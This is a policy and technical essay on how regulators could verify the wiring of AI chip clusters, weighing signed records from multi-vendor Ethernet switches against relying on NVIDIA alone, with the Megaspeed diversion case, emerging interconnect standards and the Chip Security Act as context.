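The claims that Megaspeed was diverting NVIDIA chips to China show how difficult diversion can be to judge from outside. Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that bought NVIDIA chips for data centers in Malaysia. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that NVIDIA had sent employees to those data centers and that they found no evidence of diversion. When senators pressed him, he added that Megaspeed had seemed not to want the visitors to look at some boxes of chips not yet installed. NVIDIA's general counsel then stopped shipments to the company, according to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent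 to M'sia diverted* (2026).

*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed kept importing NVIDIA chips after NVIDIA said it had cut the company off in 2025. Server makers and resellers handle many NVIDIA chips, so this doesn't prove that NVIDIA broke its own ban. According to reports in late November 2026, a GB300 NVL72 rack was in a Shanghai data center linked to a former Megaspeed executive. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the rack, said it was investigating (*Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

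Senators also questioned Huang about his undisclosed relationship with that executive (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee accused Huang of "willful blindness" (CBS News, *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks*, 2026).

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang denied that NVIDIA had ignored a breach. He said he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, that he never gave the executive confidential information, and that NVIDIA had not knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone who would divert them. Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to lead a count of its GPUs (CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026)). The investigations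 are still open, but NVIDIA's own employees carried out the visits Huang relied on, at one of its customers.

Signed reports from devices could improve on such visits, even if NVIDIA made all the devices. NVIDIA normally ships the same firmware to every customer, so the switches in a favored customer's racks would list their neighbors as accurately as anyone else's. NVIDIA would more likely be lenient afterward, by letting its verification service pass a report that should have failed or by telling nobody about a mismatch it noticed. A regulator could avoid both problems by collecting the signed reports directly and checking them itself. NVIDIA could then protect a customer only by supplying special firmware or false certificates, which is much more serious than failing to follow up on a suspicious visit.

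Commercial pressure could do more harm if it affected a product's design. If enough large customers didn't want their switches to list neighbors, NVIDIA could leave the feature out or let operators turn it off. Every NVIDIA switch would then have the same gap, even if no one had lied.

### Operators that design their own equipment

The first case in the table assumes that the operator and the vendor are different companies. Google designs its TPU chips, the links between them and the switches that join them, and it also runs the clusters. If Google were the dishonest party, it could change the firmware on both the chips and the switches, so a report from a Google switch would add very little to one from a Google chip.

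The way Google connects TPUs makes the problem worse. A group of Ironwood TPUs, which Google introduced in 2025, can contain 9,216 chips in blocks of 64. Optical switches join the blocks by steering light between fibers, and Google's software can change which blocks connect. The switches don't read the data, so they can't independently identify the chips at the other end of a fiber. The best record of the current layout is in Google's control software.

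A network card from an outside vendor such as NVIDIA would be more independent of Google. Installed in each TPU server, it could record traffic that left the group, using firmware that Google couldn't sign. It would miss traffic on the direct links between TPUs, and Google would have to redesign its servers to use it. Google might also object to a competitor's equipment recording how it builds its clusters. NVIDIA would have little reason to cover for Google, but a regulator might wonder whether it would be as careful to avoid false alarms.

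Google also rents out clusters of NVIDIA GPUs, which use NVIDIA network cards. A regulator that suspects Google should discount evidence from Google's own switches in these clusters, but the NVIDIA devices provide independent evidence. When NVIDIA is the operator, its devices are the ones to discount. NVIDIA runs large clusters for its own research, including Eos, which has 4,608 H100 GPUs on an InfiniBand network. An all-NVIDIA cluster that NVIDIA runs is as self-supplied as a TPU cluster, so another vendor's switches would provide more useful evidence there than in a customer's data center.

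Huawei is in a similar position in China. Its CloudMatrix 384 system uses Huawei CPUs and connects 384 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips over the company's own links and switches. Huawei also offers the system through its own cloud service. A foreign regulator would have to consider that the Chinese government could give Huawei orders as both vendor and operator. NVIDIA equipment would be separate from Huawei and the Chinese government, but the United States has restricted sales to Huawei since 2019, and China would be unlikely to accept NVIDIA as a witness after the H20 dispute. The United States would be just as unlikely to accept Huawei's switches in an American cluster. Both governments might accept a supplier from a third country, though its switches could easily contain an American company's switching chips.

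## The case for multi-vendor Ethernet networks as independent witnesses

If a GPU and a switch from NVIDIA might contain the same error, an obvious remedy is to put another company's device at one end of the cable. Ethernet makes this practical because its specifications are public and many companies sell compatible switches. Nobody appears to have published the full argument for using those switches as independent witnesses, but it needs four premises:

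- Operators can buy switches from companies other than the one that makes their AI chips.
- Those switches can record what connects to them.
- Someone can sign the records with keys that the chip vendor doesn't hold.
- The switch maker and the chip vendor are unlikely to make the same error or to collude.

### Buying switches from another company

Operators of the largest clusters already mix suppliers. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* describes Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), a protocol that spreads traffic over many routes so that training jobs can survive a failed link. Engineers built MRC into network cards from NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom, and added its routing method, SRv6, to NVIDIA's Spectrum switches and to Arista switches with Broadcom chips. OpenAI has trained models for ChatGPT on networks that use MRC, including those at Microsoft's Fairwater site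 and Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, according to Converge Digest's *Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Redesigns Ethernet for 100,000-GPU AI Clusters*.

A cluster that uses Ethernet doesn't necessarily have a second vendor. NVIDIA had the largest share of data-center Ethernet switch sales early in 2026, at 21.5% by IDC's count, and it names OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle as users of its Spectrum-X Ethernet. A rule that required Ethernet but not a second vendor could leave NVIDIA equipment at both ends of every cable.

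The rule would have to specify who designed the switching chip and who wrote the switch's software, because the switch's brand may not reveal either. For example, Meta's *OCP Summit 2025* (2025) announced a switch called Minipack3N, which runs Meta's own software, FBOSS, on NVIDIA's Spectrum-4 chip.

Cost is a smaller obstacle in a new cluster than in a working one. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) estimates that 1,500 switches with Broadcom chips, enough for 32,000 GPUs, would cost $50 million, but the unit price it lists, $66,336, implies about $100 million. At $30,000 each, the GPUs would cost $960 million, so the switches would add about 5% to 10% to that. The operator of a new cluster would have to buy switches from someone anyway. Replacing the switches in a working cluster is harder to justify, since the operator would pay for switches twice and lose training time.

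### What an Ethernet switch can record

A switch's own circuits detect which ports have a working link, measure how fast each link runs, and count the data passing through each port. A server can't falsify these measurements by reporting false information, although it can turn off a link or send meaningless data to disguise a pattern.

The switch provides much weaker evidence of what is at the other end of a cable. Ethernet devices usually identify themselves with the Link Layer Discovery Protocol (LLDP). Each device regularly sends its name and port number from each port, and the neighboring device stores them. LLDP messages carry no signature, so a server full of GPUs could be identified as a storage server. The switch also reads a network card's address from its packets, but software on the server can often change that address.

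| Information | How the switch gets it | Could the server falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a port has a working link, and its speed | Its own circuits | No, but the server can turn the link off |
| Amount of data through the port | Its own counters | Only by sending extra data |
| Address of the card | The card's packets | Often |
| Name of the card or server | LLDP messages | Yes |
| Which GPU uses the card | Not available | – |
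| Connections over NVLink | Not available | – |

The last two rows follow from where the switch sits. In the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification v1.0.2* (2026), a standard for Ethernet in AI clusters, traffic begins and ends at a "fabric endpoint", a network address on a card. The AI chip is behind that endpoint. One card can have several endpoints and even contain its own small switch, so the number of addresses on a port doesn't give the number of GPUs behind it.

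MRC could give switches a little more information, because the sending card writes a route into each packet. A switch might receive packets whose routes include a switch missing from the operator's map. That would be good evidence of an undeclared connection, though only if the undeclared switch used the same routing method.

The operator's controller, the program that collects data from all the switches, may also show information that didn't come from them. Cisco's *High-Performance AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a design with AMD GPUs and Cisco switches. Cisco's controller, Nexus Dashboard, reports congestion and lost packets across the network, and it can also show which GPUs a job is using. It gets the job information from SLURM, a program that assigns work to servers. The operator runs SLURM, so the controller's record of which GPUs a job is using depends partly on what the operator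 declares.

### A cluster of 10,000 GPUs

Suppose an operator connects 139 full GB300 racks, each with 72 NVIDIA GPUs, through another company's Ethernet switches. If the racks follow NVIDIA's design, each of the 10,008 GPUs has a network card with two ports, so 20,016 cables run from the cards to the switches. The racks also contain 180,144 NVLink connections. The switches would record one end of each of the 20,016 cables but nothing about NVLink.

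Those records would still be very useful if the operator declared the racks as two separate clusters of 70 and 69. If any declared switch connected the two groups, the switch maker's records would show a path between them, whatever NVIDIA's cards reported.

The operator might try to avoid this by moving one cable from every card to an undeclared switch. The declared switches would then have 72 active ports per rack instead of the 144 in NVIDIA's design. The operator could claim to have connected only one port per card to save money, but an inspector would know to check the other ports.

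The contents of each rack are harder to establish. Switches record individual cards, so a regulator needs other evidence, such as NVIDIA's device certificates or an inspector's list of serial numbers, to group the cards into racks. The number of cards also may not match the number of GPUs. The operator could connect only one card in each of a rack's 18 trays and use NVLink to carry data from the other 54 GPUs to the 18 with connected cards. The switches would then record 2,502 cards for the same 10,008 GPUs.

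That trick would slow training, but an operator who mainly wanted to hide GPUs might accept the delay. One copy of the gradients for a trillion-parameter model is 2 terabytes, which takes 0.28 seconds to leave a rack through 72 network cards and 1.1 seconds through 18.

To count the GPUs in each rack, the regulator would have to rely on data from NVIDIA's GPUs and NVLink switches. It could reduce its dependence on NVIDIA by assuming that every connected rack holds its maximum of 72 GPUs unless the operator proves otherwise. An operator with half-empty racks would then have a reason to invite an inspection. This rule would work well for a limit on cluster size, but it would overstate the computation in a training run that used only some of the GPUs.

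### Whose key signs the record

NVIDIA doesn't normally hold the keys of a device that another company designed. *Thor Ultra NIC for AI and HPC Network Infrastructures* (Shah, 2026) describes a Broadcom network card with its own root of trust and a protected identity unique to each device. The card supports SPDM, the same attestation protocol NVIDIA uses. Someone who stole NVIDIA's keys could not use them to imitate this card. A switch maker can protect its devices the same way.

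Signed switch firmware isn't enough, though, because the regulator needs the list of neighbors to be signed too. Controllers commonly collect such lists over an encrypted connection using gNMI, a standard interface for managing network devices. The controller can then verify that the data came from the switch, but the connection leaves no signature that a third party could check later, so an operator could edit the list before passing it on.

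Giantsidi and colleagues (2025), in *TNIC*, built a research network card with two security properties. "Transferable authentication" lets the recipient of a message prove to others who sent it, and non-equivocation prevents a device from making conflicting statements to different recipients. A switch with both properties could not give the operator one list of neighbors and the regulator another. They kept the trusted part of the card small enough to verify its security mathematically, which would be much harder for a whole switch.

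A switch with a TPM could produce a signed list from existing parts:

1. The regulator sends the switch a nonce.
2. The switch's operating system writes a list of its ports, with the speed, neighbor and traffic count for each, and computes a hash of the list.
3. It adds the hash to one of the TPM's registers.
4. The TPM signs the registers together with the nonce.
5. The regulator checks the signature, confirms from the startup measurements that the switch is running approved software, and compares the signed hash with the list.

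The result is only as reliable as the approved software, and on many Ethernet switches the operator chooses that software. A large operator can build its own version of SONiC, and Meta writes its own software, FBOSS. A regulator that accepted such switches in place of NVIDIA's would depend less on NVIDIA but more on the operator, who usually has the stronger motive to hide a connection. Minipack3N would be a particularly poor source of independent evidence in a Meta cluster with NVIDIA GPUs, because NVIDIA also makes the switch's chip and Meta writes its software.

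SONiC has an advantage here because the regulator's engineers could review its public code without a vendor's permission. An operator could still change the code, but it would have to submit the new version for approval.

### Shared chips, software and customers

Switches from different brands often contain the same Broadcom chips. Rallies' *Broadcom Debuts Quantum-Safe Gen8 128G Fibre Channel Platforms* cites a JPMorgan figure that gives Broadcom about 80% of the market for high-speed Ethernet switching and routing chips. This secondhand figure is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's share of switch sales, since NVIDIA uses its own chips, but it may cover only chips sold to other companies. Broadcom is still clearly the usual choice. When AMD compared the cost of a network using its cards with one using a competitor's, it assumed Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 switching chips in both.

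How much it matters that several switch brands use Broadcom chips depends on the cable. A cable from an NVIDIA card to an Arista switch has an NVIDIA chip at one end and a Broadcom chip at the other, so it makes no difference that other brands also use Broadcom. A cable between an Arista leaf switch and another brand's spine switch may have the same Broadcom chip at both ends. An operator could avoid that by using Cisco's Silicon One chips in one of the two layers. Cisco announced the newest of these, the G300, in February 2026, with the same 102.4 terabits per second of capacity as Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Cisco’s Silicon One G300 as the dominant AI networking fabric* (2026)).

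Shared software is probably a bigger risk than shared chips for a list of neighbors, because the chip detects a link and counts its data, but the operating system reads the LLDP messages and builds the list.

Another objection is that NVIDIA's network cards often stay in place when an operator changes switch vendors. This is an advantage for checking the cable between card and switch, because different companies then make the equipment at each end. Replacing the card with a Broadcom one could be worse if the switch also had a Broadcom chip. The drawback of keeping the NVIDIA card is that NVIDIA would be the only source of evidence about which GPU uses which card inside the server.

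| GPU | Network card | Switching chip | Companies on the GPU-to-card link | Companies on the card-to-switch cable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | 1 | 1 |
| NVIDIA | NVIDIA | Broadcom | 1 | 2 |
| NVIDIA | Broadcom | Broadcom | 2 | 1 |
| NVIDIA | AMD | Cisco | 2 | 2 |

The setup in the last row gives the regulator the best evidence, but an operator can't build it from a standard GB300 rack, which comes with NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 cards. Even cards from separate companies may share parts. Rambus, which licenses chip designs, sells ready-made circuits for Ultra Ethernet's encryption to makers of network cards (Semiconductor Engineering's *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC*).

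Collusion between NVIDIA and a rival seems unlikely. A switch maker caught falsifying records to protect NVIDIA would risk losing its own customers and gain little. NVIDIA does work with Broadcom and AMD on protocols such as MRC, but the main risk there is that engineers at all three companies could misunderstand the shared specification in the same way.

Pressure from a shared customer is more plausible. An operator that spends billions with both companies could ask each for a setting that hides certain ports, and neither would have to know about the other request. If the signed report included that setting, the regulator could refuse reports from devices with it turned on. NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Cisco, Arista and HPE are all based in the United States, so mixing these suppliers would not protect against an American government order.

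### Making the records match

When a network uses equipment from several companies, a regulator also has to combine records from different tools. In the MRC work alone, the switches ran three operating systems: Cumulus, SONiC and Arista's EOS.

Small differences in how records are formatted could look like cheating. For example, Cisco's N9364E-SG2 switch can run as 64 ports of 800 gigabits per second or 128 ports of 400. If a network card's software counted its two cables as one 800-gigabit connection and the switch counted them as two 400-gigabit connections, the records for the 139 racks would differ by 10,008 connections even though nothing was wrong.

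This problem is annoying but manageable, because a topology record needs only a few fields. For each port, the regulator needs the device's identity, the neighbor's identity, the link speed, the amount of traffic and the time. If the 139-rack cluster had two layers of switches and as many cables between switches as between cards and switches, it would have 40,032 cables with 80,064 ends. At 100 bytes per end, the complete record would be about 8 megabytes. Vendors could keep their own management tools and add an export for this one file.

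Producing the file with the same program on every switch would be easier, but it would bring back a shared source of error. It would be better for the regulator to publish the format with test cases, such as a disconnected cable and a split port, and let each vendor write its own program. The vendors might still make some of the same mistakes, but the test cases should catch the common ones.

### What the new standards specify

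Three recent efforts to adapt Ethernet to AI clusters contain some of the parts needed for a signed topology record, but none appears to define one.

Ultra Ethernet is a standard for the scale-out fabric. Its consortium published version 1.0 in June 2025, and the latest version, 1.0.3, is mostly corrections (Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026)). The standard identifies an endpoint by its IP address, which an operator can assign freely. Devices use LLDP to agree on optional features for a link, such as resending damaged data.

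*Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) explains the standard's optional encryption. A group of endpoints forms a "secure domain", and a management program gives every member the same secret key. The design treats switches as untrusted and doesn't give them the key, so they can't read the encrypted parts of a packet or check that the sender is genuine. They can still mark a packet to warn of congestion.

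This encryption protects the customer's data well but is of limited use to a regulator. Because the members share a key, a valid packet shows that someone in the group sent it but doesn't let an outsider prove who. The management program's membership list would be more informative, since it shows which endpoints could exchange encrypted data. But the operator would probably run that program and could turn encryption off.

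Ultra Ethernet also identifies each parallel job, such as a training run, by a number called a JobID. Records of which endpoints used the same JobID would come close to showing which GPUs trained a model together. But the operator's software assigns the JobIDs and could give different ones to two halves of the same training run.

UALink competes with NVLink for the scale-up fabric. *Introducing UALink 200G 1.0 Specification* (Kalyanasundharam, 2025) describes a group of up to 1,024 AI chips, each with a 10-bit number. Every port on a UALink switch connects to a different chip, with no network card in between. A device can query the device at the other end of a link for its device and port numbers, so a switch could list the AI chips themselves. However, the numbers are labels, and nothing in the description suggests that the chip signs its response.

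UALink also has optional encryption between chips, and Kalyanasundharam's diagram of a typical system shows a TPM in each switch unit. A central controller collects telemetry and divides the chips into groups. Converge Digest's *UALink 2.0 Adds In-Network Compute, Chiplet Support and 200G Performance* reports that the second version added centralized management, and the UALink Consortium's *Specifications* page lists standard interfaces for it, including gNMI. The consortium released that version well before products based on the first reached the market, according to *UALink 2.0 Targets NVIDIA’s Grip on AI Interconnects*. A signed record may therefore be easier to add to UALink than to a standard with millions of devices in use.

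Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking (ESUN), a project of the Open Compute Project, is meant for groups of more than 1,000 GPUs. NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom were among its 12 founding members. Converge Digest's *OCP Releases ESUN 1.0 Spec for Ethernet-Based Scale-Up AI Fabrics* (2026) explains that ESUN replaces the usual IP header with a four-byte header and sends data by Ethernet address. IP-based encryption therefore doesn't work, but ESUN networks can use MACsec, which encrypts the traffic on each cable separately.

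MACsec could help a topology witness more than Ultra Ethernet's encryption does, because the switch holds a key for each of its links. That key would be cryptographic evidence of the neighbor's identity if the two devices agreed on it after exchanging certificates. If the operator typed the same password into both devices, the key would show only that the operator had set up the link.

| | Ultra Ethernet | UALink | ESUN |
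|---|---|---|---|
| Fabric | Scale-out | Scale-up | Scale-up |
| Device identity | IP address | 10-bit number | Ethernet address |
| Encryption (optional) | Between endpoints | Between AI chips | On each cable |
| Link information | LLDP messages, congestion signals | Neighbor's device and port numbers, telemetry | Congestion signals |
| Signed topology record | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent |

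### AMD's Helios rack

AMD's Helios shows how a company other than the chip designer could supply independent evidence of the wiring inside a rack. Like NVIDIA's GB300 rack, it has 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays. It connects them with UALink over Ethernet, which carries UALink traffic through ordinary Ethernet switching chips. In its brochure for the rack, AMD lists six switch trays and invites other manufacturers to build their own versions.

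Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns the network equipment maker Juniper, says it was the first to offer Helios with built-in Ethernet for the scale-up fabric (HPE, 2025). *204.8T of Switching Capacity Per Tray in the AMD Helios AI Rack* includes Deluisio's (2026) photograph of the placard for the Helios switch tray, taken at a trade show in June 2026. Each tray has two Broadcom Tomahawk 6 chips and runs SONiC.

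Each GPU has 18 connections to the switch trays, for a total of 1,296 per rack. If these are spread evenly, each tray has 216, or three for each GPU, so data from a single HPE tray could be used to count all 72 GPUs. If a bug in AMD's GPUs left some links out of their reports, the Broadcom chips at the other end would still detect active ports, a check with no equivalent in NVIDIA's racks.

AMD still supplies much of the rack, including the GPUs, CPUs, DPUs and network cards for the scale-out fabric. It also supplies AMD Fabric Manager, which configures the scale-up fabric and collects data from it. Another AMD program, AMD Fabric OS, runs directly on the switches, according to AMD's *Resilient Scale-Up Networking Built for Production AI* (2026). HPE says its version uses Juniper software.

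These descriptions could all be accurate if AMD's program runs alongside SONiC and HPE added its own features. A regulator would need to find out which company's code writes the tray's list of neighbors. If it is AMD's, a bug in that code or an order from within AMD could affect the lists from both the GPUs and the switches, even though the tray carries HPE's name and Broadcom's chips. The tray's raw port counts would then be better evidence than its list, if the regulator could collect them without AMD's software.

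This kind of check may become more valuable as scale-up fabrics grow. Broadcom (2026) expects a single layer of Ethernet switches to connect groups of 128, 256 or more than 512 AI chips. Switches from outside companies would then link directly to many more of the AI chips in a cluster. But if those switches and the scale-out switches all used Broadcom chips, a regulator would be trading some of its dependence on the AI chip vendor for dependence on Broadcom. Using Cisco's chips in the scale-out switches is one way to avoid this, and Cisco already sells scale-out switches for clusters of AMD GPUs.

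## The case for a single accountable vendor

An operator that buys from several companies also divides responsibility for the record of how its cluster is wired. Suppose the network cards list 40 cables that the switches don't. If NVIDIA made the cards and Arista made the switches, each company can blame the other, and the regulator may need access to both companies' code to find out who is right. If NVIDIA made everything, the regulator can go to one company that has the engineers and source code to find the fault.

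NVIDIA could also produce a more complete map than anyone else. The eight-rack GB300 installation has 13,248 connections: 10,368 over NVLink, 576 between a GPU and its network card, and 2,304 cables in the scale-out network, which carries traffic between GPUs. With suitable firmware, NVIDIA's devices could record all of them. If the operator replaced the 44 scale-out switches with another firm's, NVIDIA's devices could still record 91% of the connections, while the other firm's could record only 17%.

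Repairs would be simpler too. If cards and switches both failed to report links in a power-saving state, NVIDIA could fix them, test them together and release one update. Operators would still have to install it, but attestation would show which devices were running the old version. A bad update can spread just as quickly, however. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

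Nobody appears to have published this argument for cluster topology, but a close relative of it is well known in research on AI governance.

### A lever in the supply chain

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments can regulate computing power more easily than data or algorithms. Large clusters are hard to hide, governments can deny chips to particular users, and chips can be counted. Very few companies control the supply chain, so a rule that binds them can affect nearly everyone who trains a large model. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments use this leverage to learn who is developing AI, direct resources toward beneficial uses, and enforce restrictions.

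Later work has built on the idea. O'Gara and colleagues point to concentrated supply at TSMC, which manufactures chips, NVIDIA, which designs them, and ASML, which makes manufacturing equipment. They add that high-end AI data center chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so regulating them need not disturb the rest of the industry. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies could play a similar role by keeping records on their customers and helping to enforce rules.

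For topology, the best argument for working with one vendor is that a US rule requiring NVIDIA to put signed neighbor lists in its next generation of products would reach most new clusters within a few years. To get the same result in a mixed market, a regulator would have to deal with Broadcom, Cisco, Arista, AMD and several standards groups.

But a regulator that can make a company do something may still not know whether the company has done it. Concentration reduces the number of companies a regulator has to instruct and, by the same amount, the number of independent sources of evidence. Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that badly designed compute governance could harm privacy and concentrate power.

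A regulator could also estimate how many GPUs exist without relying on NVIDIA's word, by using production records from TSMC, which manufactures chips for NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Broadcom. Those records wouldn't show how anyone had connected the GPUs.

### Whether liability would work

Even in an all-NVIDIA cluster, NVIDIA could deny that a false record was its fault, because the operator plugs in the cables and runs the management software, and other manufacturers assemble many of the racks.

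Contracts can also limit what a vendor owes. After the CrowdStrike failure, Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million. Although nobody disputed that CrowdStrike's update had caused the crashes, the company's lawyers replied that the contract capped its liability at a few million dollars.

A law could assign responsibility in advance without requiring a single supplier. International agreements on nuclear power make the plant's operator liable for an accident, whichever company supplied the faulty part. A law on AI clusters could similarly make one company responsible for the whole topology record, even if five companies made the equipment. That company could recover its losses from the others by contract.

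Liability deters errors only if someone is likely to find them, whoever is liable. Under US export law, for example, the maximum civil fine is roughly $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If a company makes 70 cents of gross profit on each dollar of sales and the fine is twice the sale price, the expected fine exceeds the profit only when the chance of detection is above 35%. Criminal penalties and damage to the company's reputation would lower that threshold, but they also depend on detection.

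The Megaspeed case suggests that detection often starts outside the vendor. Senator Mike Rounds said that in May 2025 Commerce Department investigators asked for records of NVIDIA's sales to Megaspeed, and that NVIDIA stopped selling to the company the next month, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). Jensen Huang told Rounds that he didn't know when NVIDIA had informed the department of its decision. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation of the company. Bloomberg's reporters, not NVIDIA, revealed the $787 million of later imports that Stanciuc describes. They also traced the GB300 rack found in China to its manufacturer, according to Bonifacic's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (2026).

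Vendor checks have some value, since NVIDIA's own visit found the boxes that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to open. But while reporters and investigators can trace a shipment of GPUs through import records and serial numbers, a cable between two racks in the same building leaves no such trail. If NVIDIA's devices failed to record the cable, an outsider would need other evidence to discover the mistake, and without it NVIDIA would have little reason to fear liability.

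### NVIDIA's own position

NVIDIA distinguishes between controls built into a chip and software that a customer chooses to run. In an August 2025 company blog post on back doors, chief security officer David Reber argued that GPUs should not have kill switches because hackers or hostile governments could find and use them. He pointed to the Clipper chip, a US government design from 1993 that encrypted phone calls but gave the authorities a way to decrypt them. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and the government abandoned it.

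Reber's objection is a good argument against a switch that turns off GPUs remotely, but a weaker one against a signed list of neighbors, which can't stop a chip from working. The list could still help a thief or a competitor by revealing the size and layout of a customer's cluster, so NVIDIA could reasonably argue for limiting who receives it.

NVIDIA's main answer to GPU smuggling is Fleet Intelligence, its location-checking tool. According to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), the tool is free, and NVIDIA has promoted it for displaying GPUs in different data centers, monitoring their health and checking their integrity cryptographically. These functions do not map how the GPUs are connected.

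EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the tool judges location from server data and how long messages take to arrive. Software can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from Shanghai, but not two neighboring buildings.

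Fleet Intelligence was originally optional, and NVIDIA gave no start date when it announced the requirement for foreign cloud companies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* summarizes an earlier report that said cloud companies in the region would have to join a monitoring program to qualify as official NVIDIA partners. An executive at a reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if this helped those customers get approval for GPUs.

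This is the accountability argument at its most persuasive, because NVIDIA can impose a condition on its customers far faster than a legislature can. It has reportedly used that power in other ways:

- It told foreign cloud companies that at least 51% of their revenue must come from outside China (Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, covers the report).
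- It requires cloud companies to hand over lists of their customers and each customer's needs before it allocates chips, and it can take chips back if a data center runs late, according to Faisal's *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (2026).

NVIDIA has not published the customer-list requirement. A regulator can't rely much on rules that a company keeps private, because the company can relax them for a favored customer without telling anyone.

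NVIDIA also has commercial reasons to monitor its customers. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of customers who bought cheaper gaming GPUs and connected them to train AI, which broke NVIDIA's terms of service. A topology record would help NVIDIA catch such customers and sell them more expensive chips. NVIDIA's interest is less clear when the record would expose a large customer that paid full price.

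NVIDIA announced the Fleet Intelligence requirement three days before Huang testified to the Senate, which suggests that political pressure also mattered. The measure may still be sincere, but NVIDIA might enforce it less strictly once Congress loses interest.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to legally requiring vendors to help verify where their chips are. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with Representative Bill Foster as co-lead, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a matching Senate bill. The original text defined a "chip security mechanism" broadly, as software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025)).

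A more specific August 2025 version, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), gave the Commerce Secretary a year to require that advanced chips have a location verification mechanism before export. It also required export license holders to notify the government about problems.

On March 26, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee replaced the text with a new version and approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The new version leaves the method of verification open.

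The bill has not become law. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported on December 4 that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it, along with two other chip bills, to the annual defense bill. The only approval they still needed was from Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Banking Committee. As Faisal describes it, the bill would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. Congress could still change the wording before a final vote.

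The Commerce Department would write and enforce the rule, but companies would probably do most of the routine checking. FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the bill, describes it as requiring chip manufacturers to detect and prevent smuggling. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that carrying out the bill would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, or about $2 million a year, which wouldn't pay for many inspectors.

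The choice of method would decide how much the government relied on NVIDIA:

| Method | Who would produce the evidence | How far it would depend on NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centers | Whoever sends the inspectors | A little if the government does, a lot if NVIDIA does |
| Company attestations | The vendor, exporter or customer | A lot if NVIDIA attests |
| Location signals | The chip and the servers that time its replies | A lot, unless someone else runs the servers and checks the chip's identity |

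The bill concerns location, but it could set a precedent for topology rules because Congress would have decided how far a chip vendor may vouch for its own products.

NVIDIA's position on the bill is unclear. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." NVIDIA is a member, but the association speaks for many companies, so the objection may not have been NVIDIA's. According to Newsroom America, Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to a request to confirm his account.

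Foster's account shows another drawback of relying on one company. Legislators had to ask NVIDIA whether a rule on NVIDIA's chips was technically possible, and if NVIDIA had said no, they would have had few ways to check. A regulator that wanted signed neighbor lists could face the same problem, though it would be in a stronger position if another switch maker had already built the feature.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

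Aviation has longer experience with manufacturers that help certify their own products. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so US law lets it delegate some of the work to the manufacturer's employees. The FAA once appointed these employees individually, and they reported to the agency. Under an arrangement that began at Boeing in 2009, Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing managers. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees were in this program, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw it.

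The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. The plane had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

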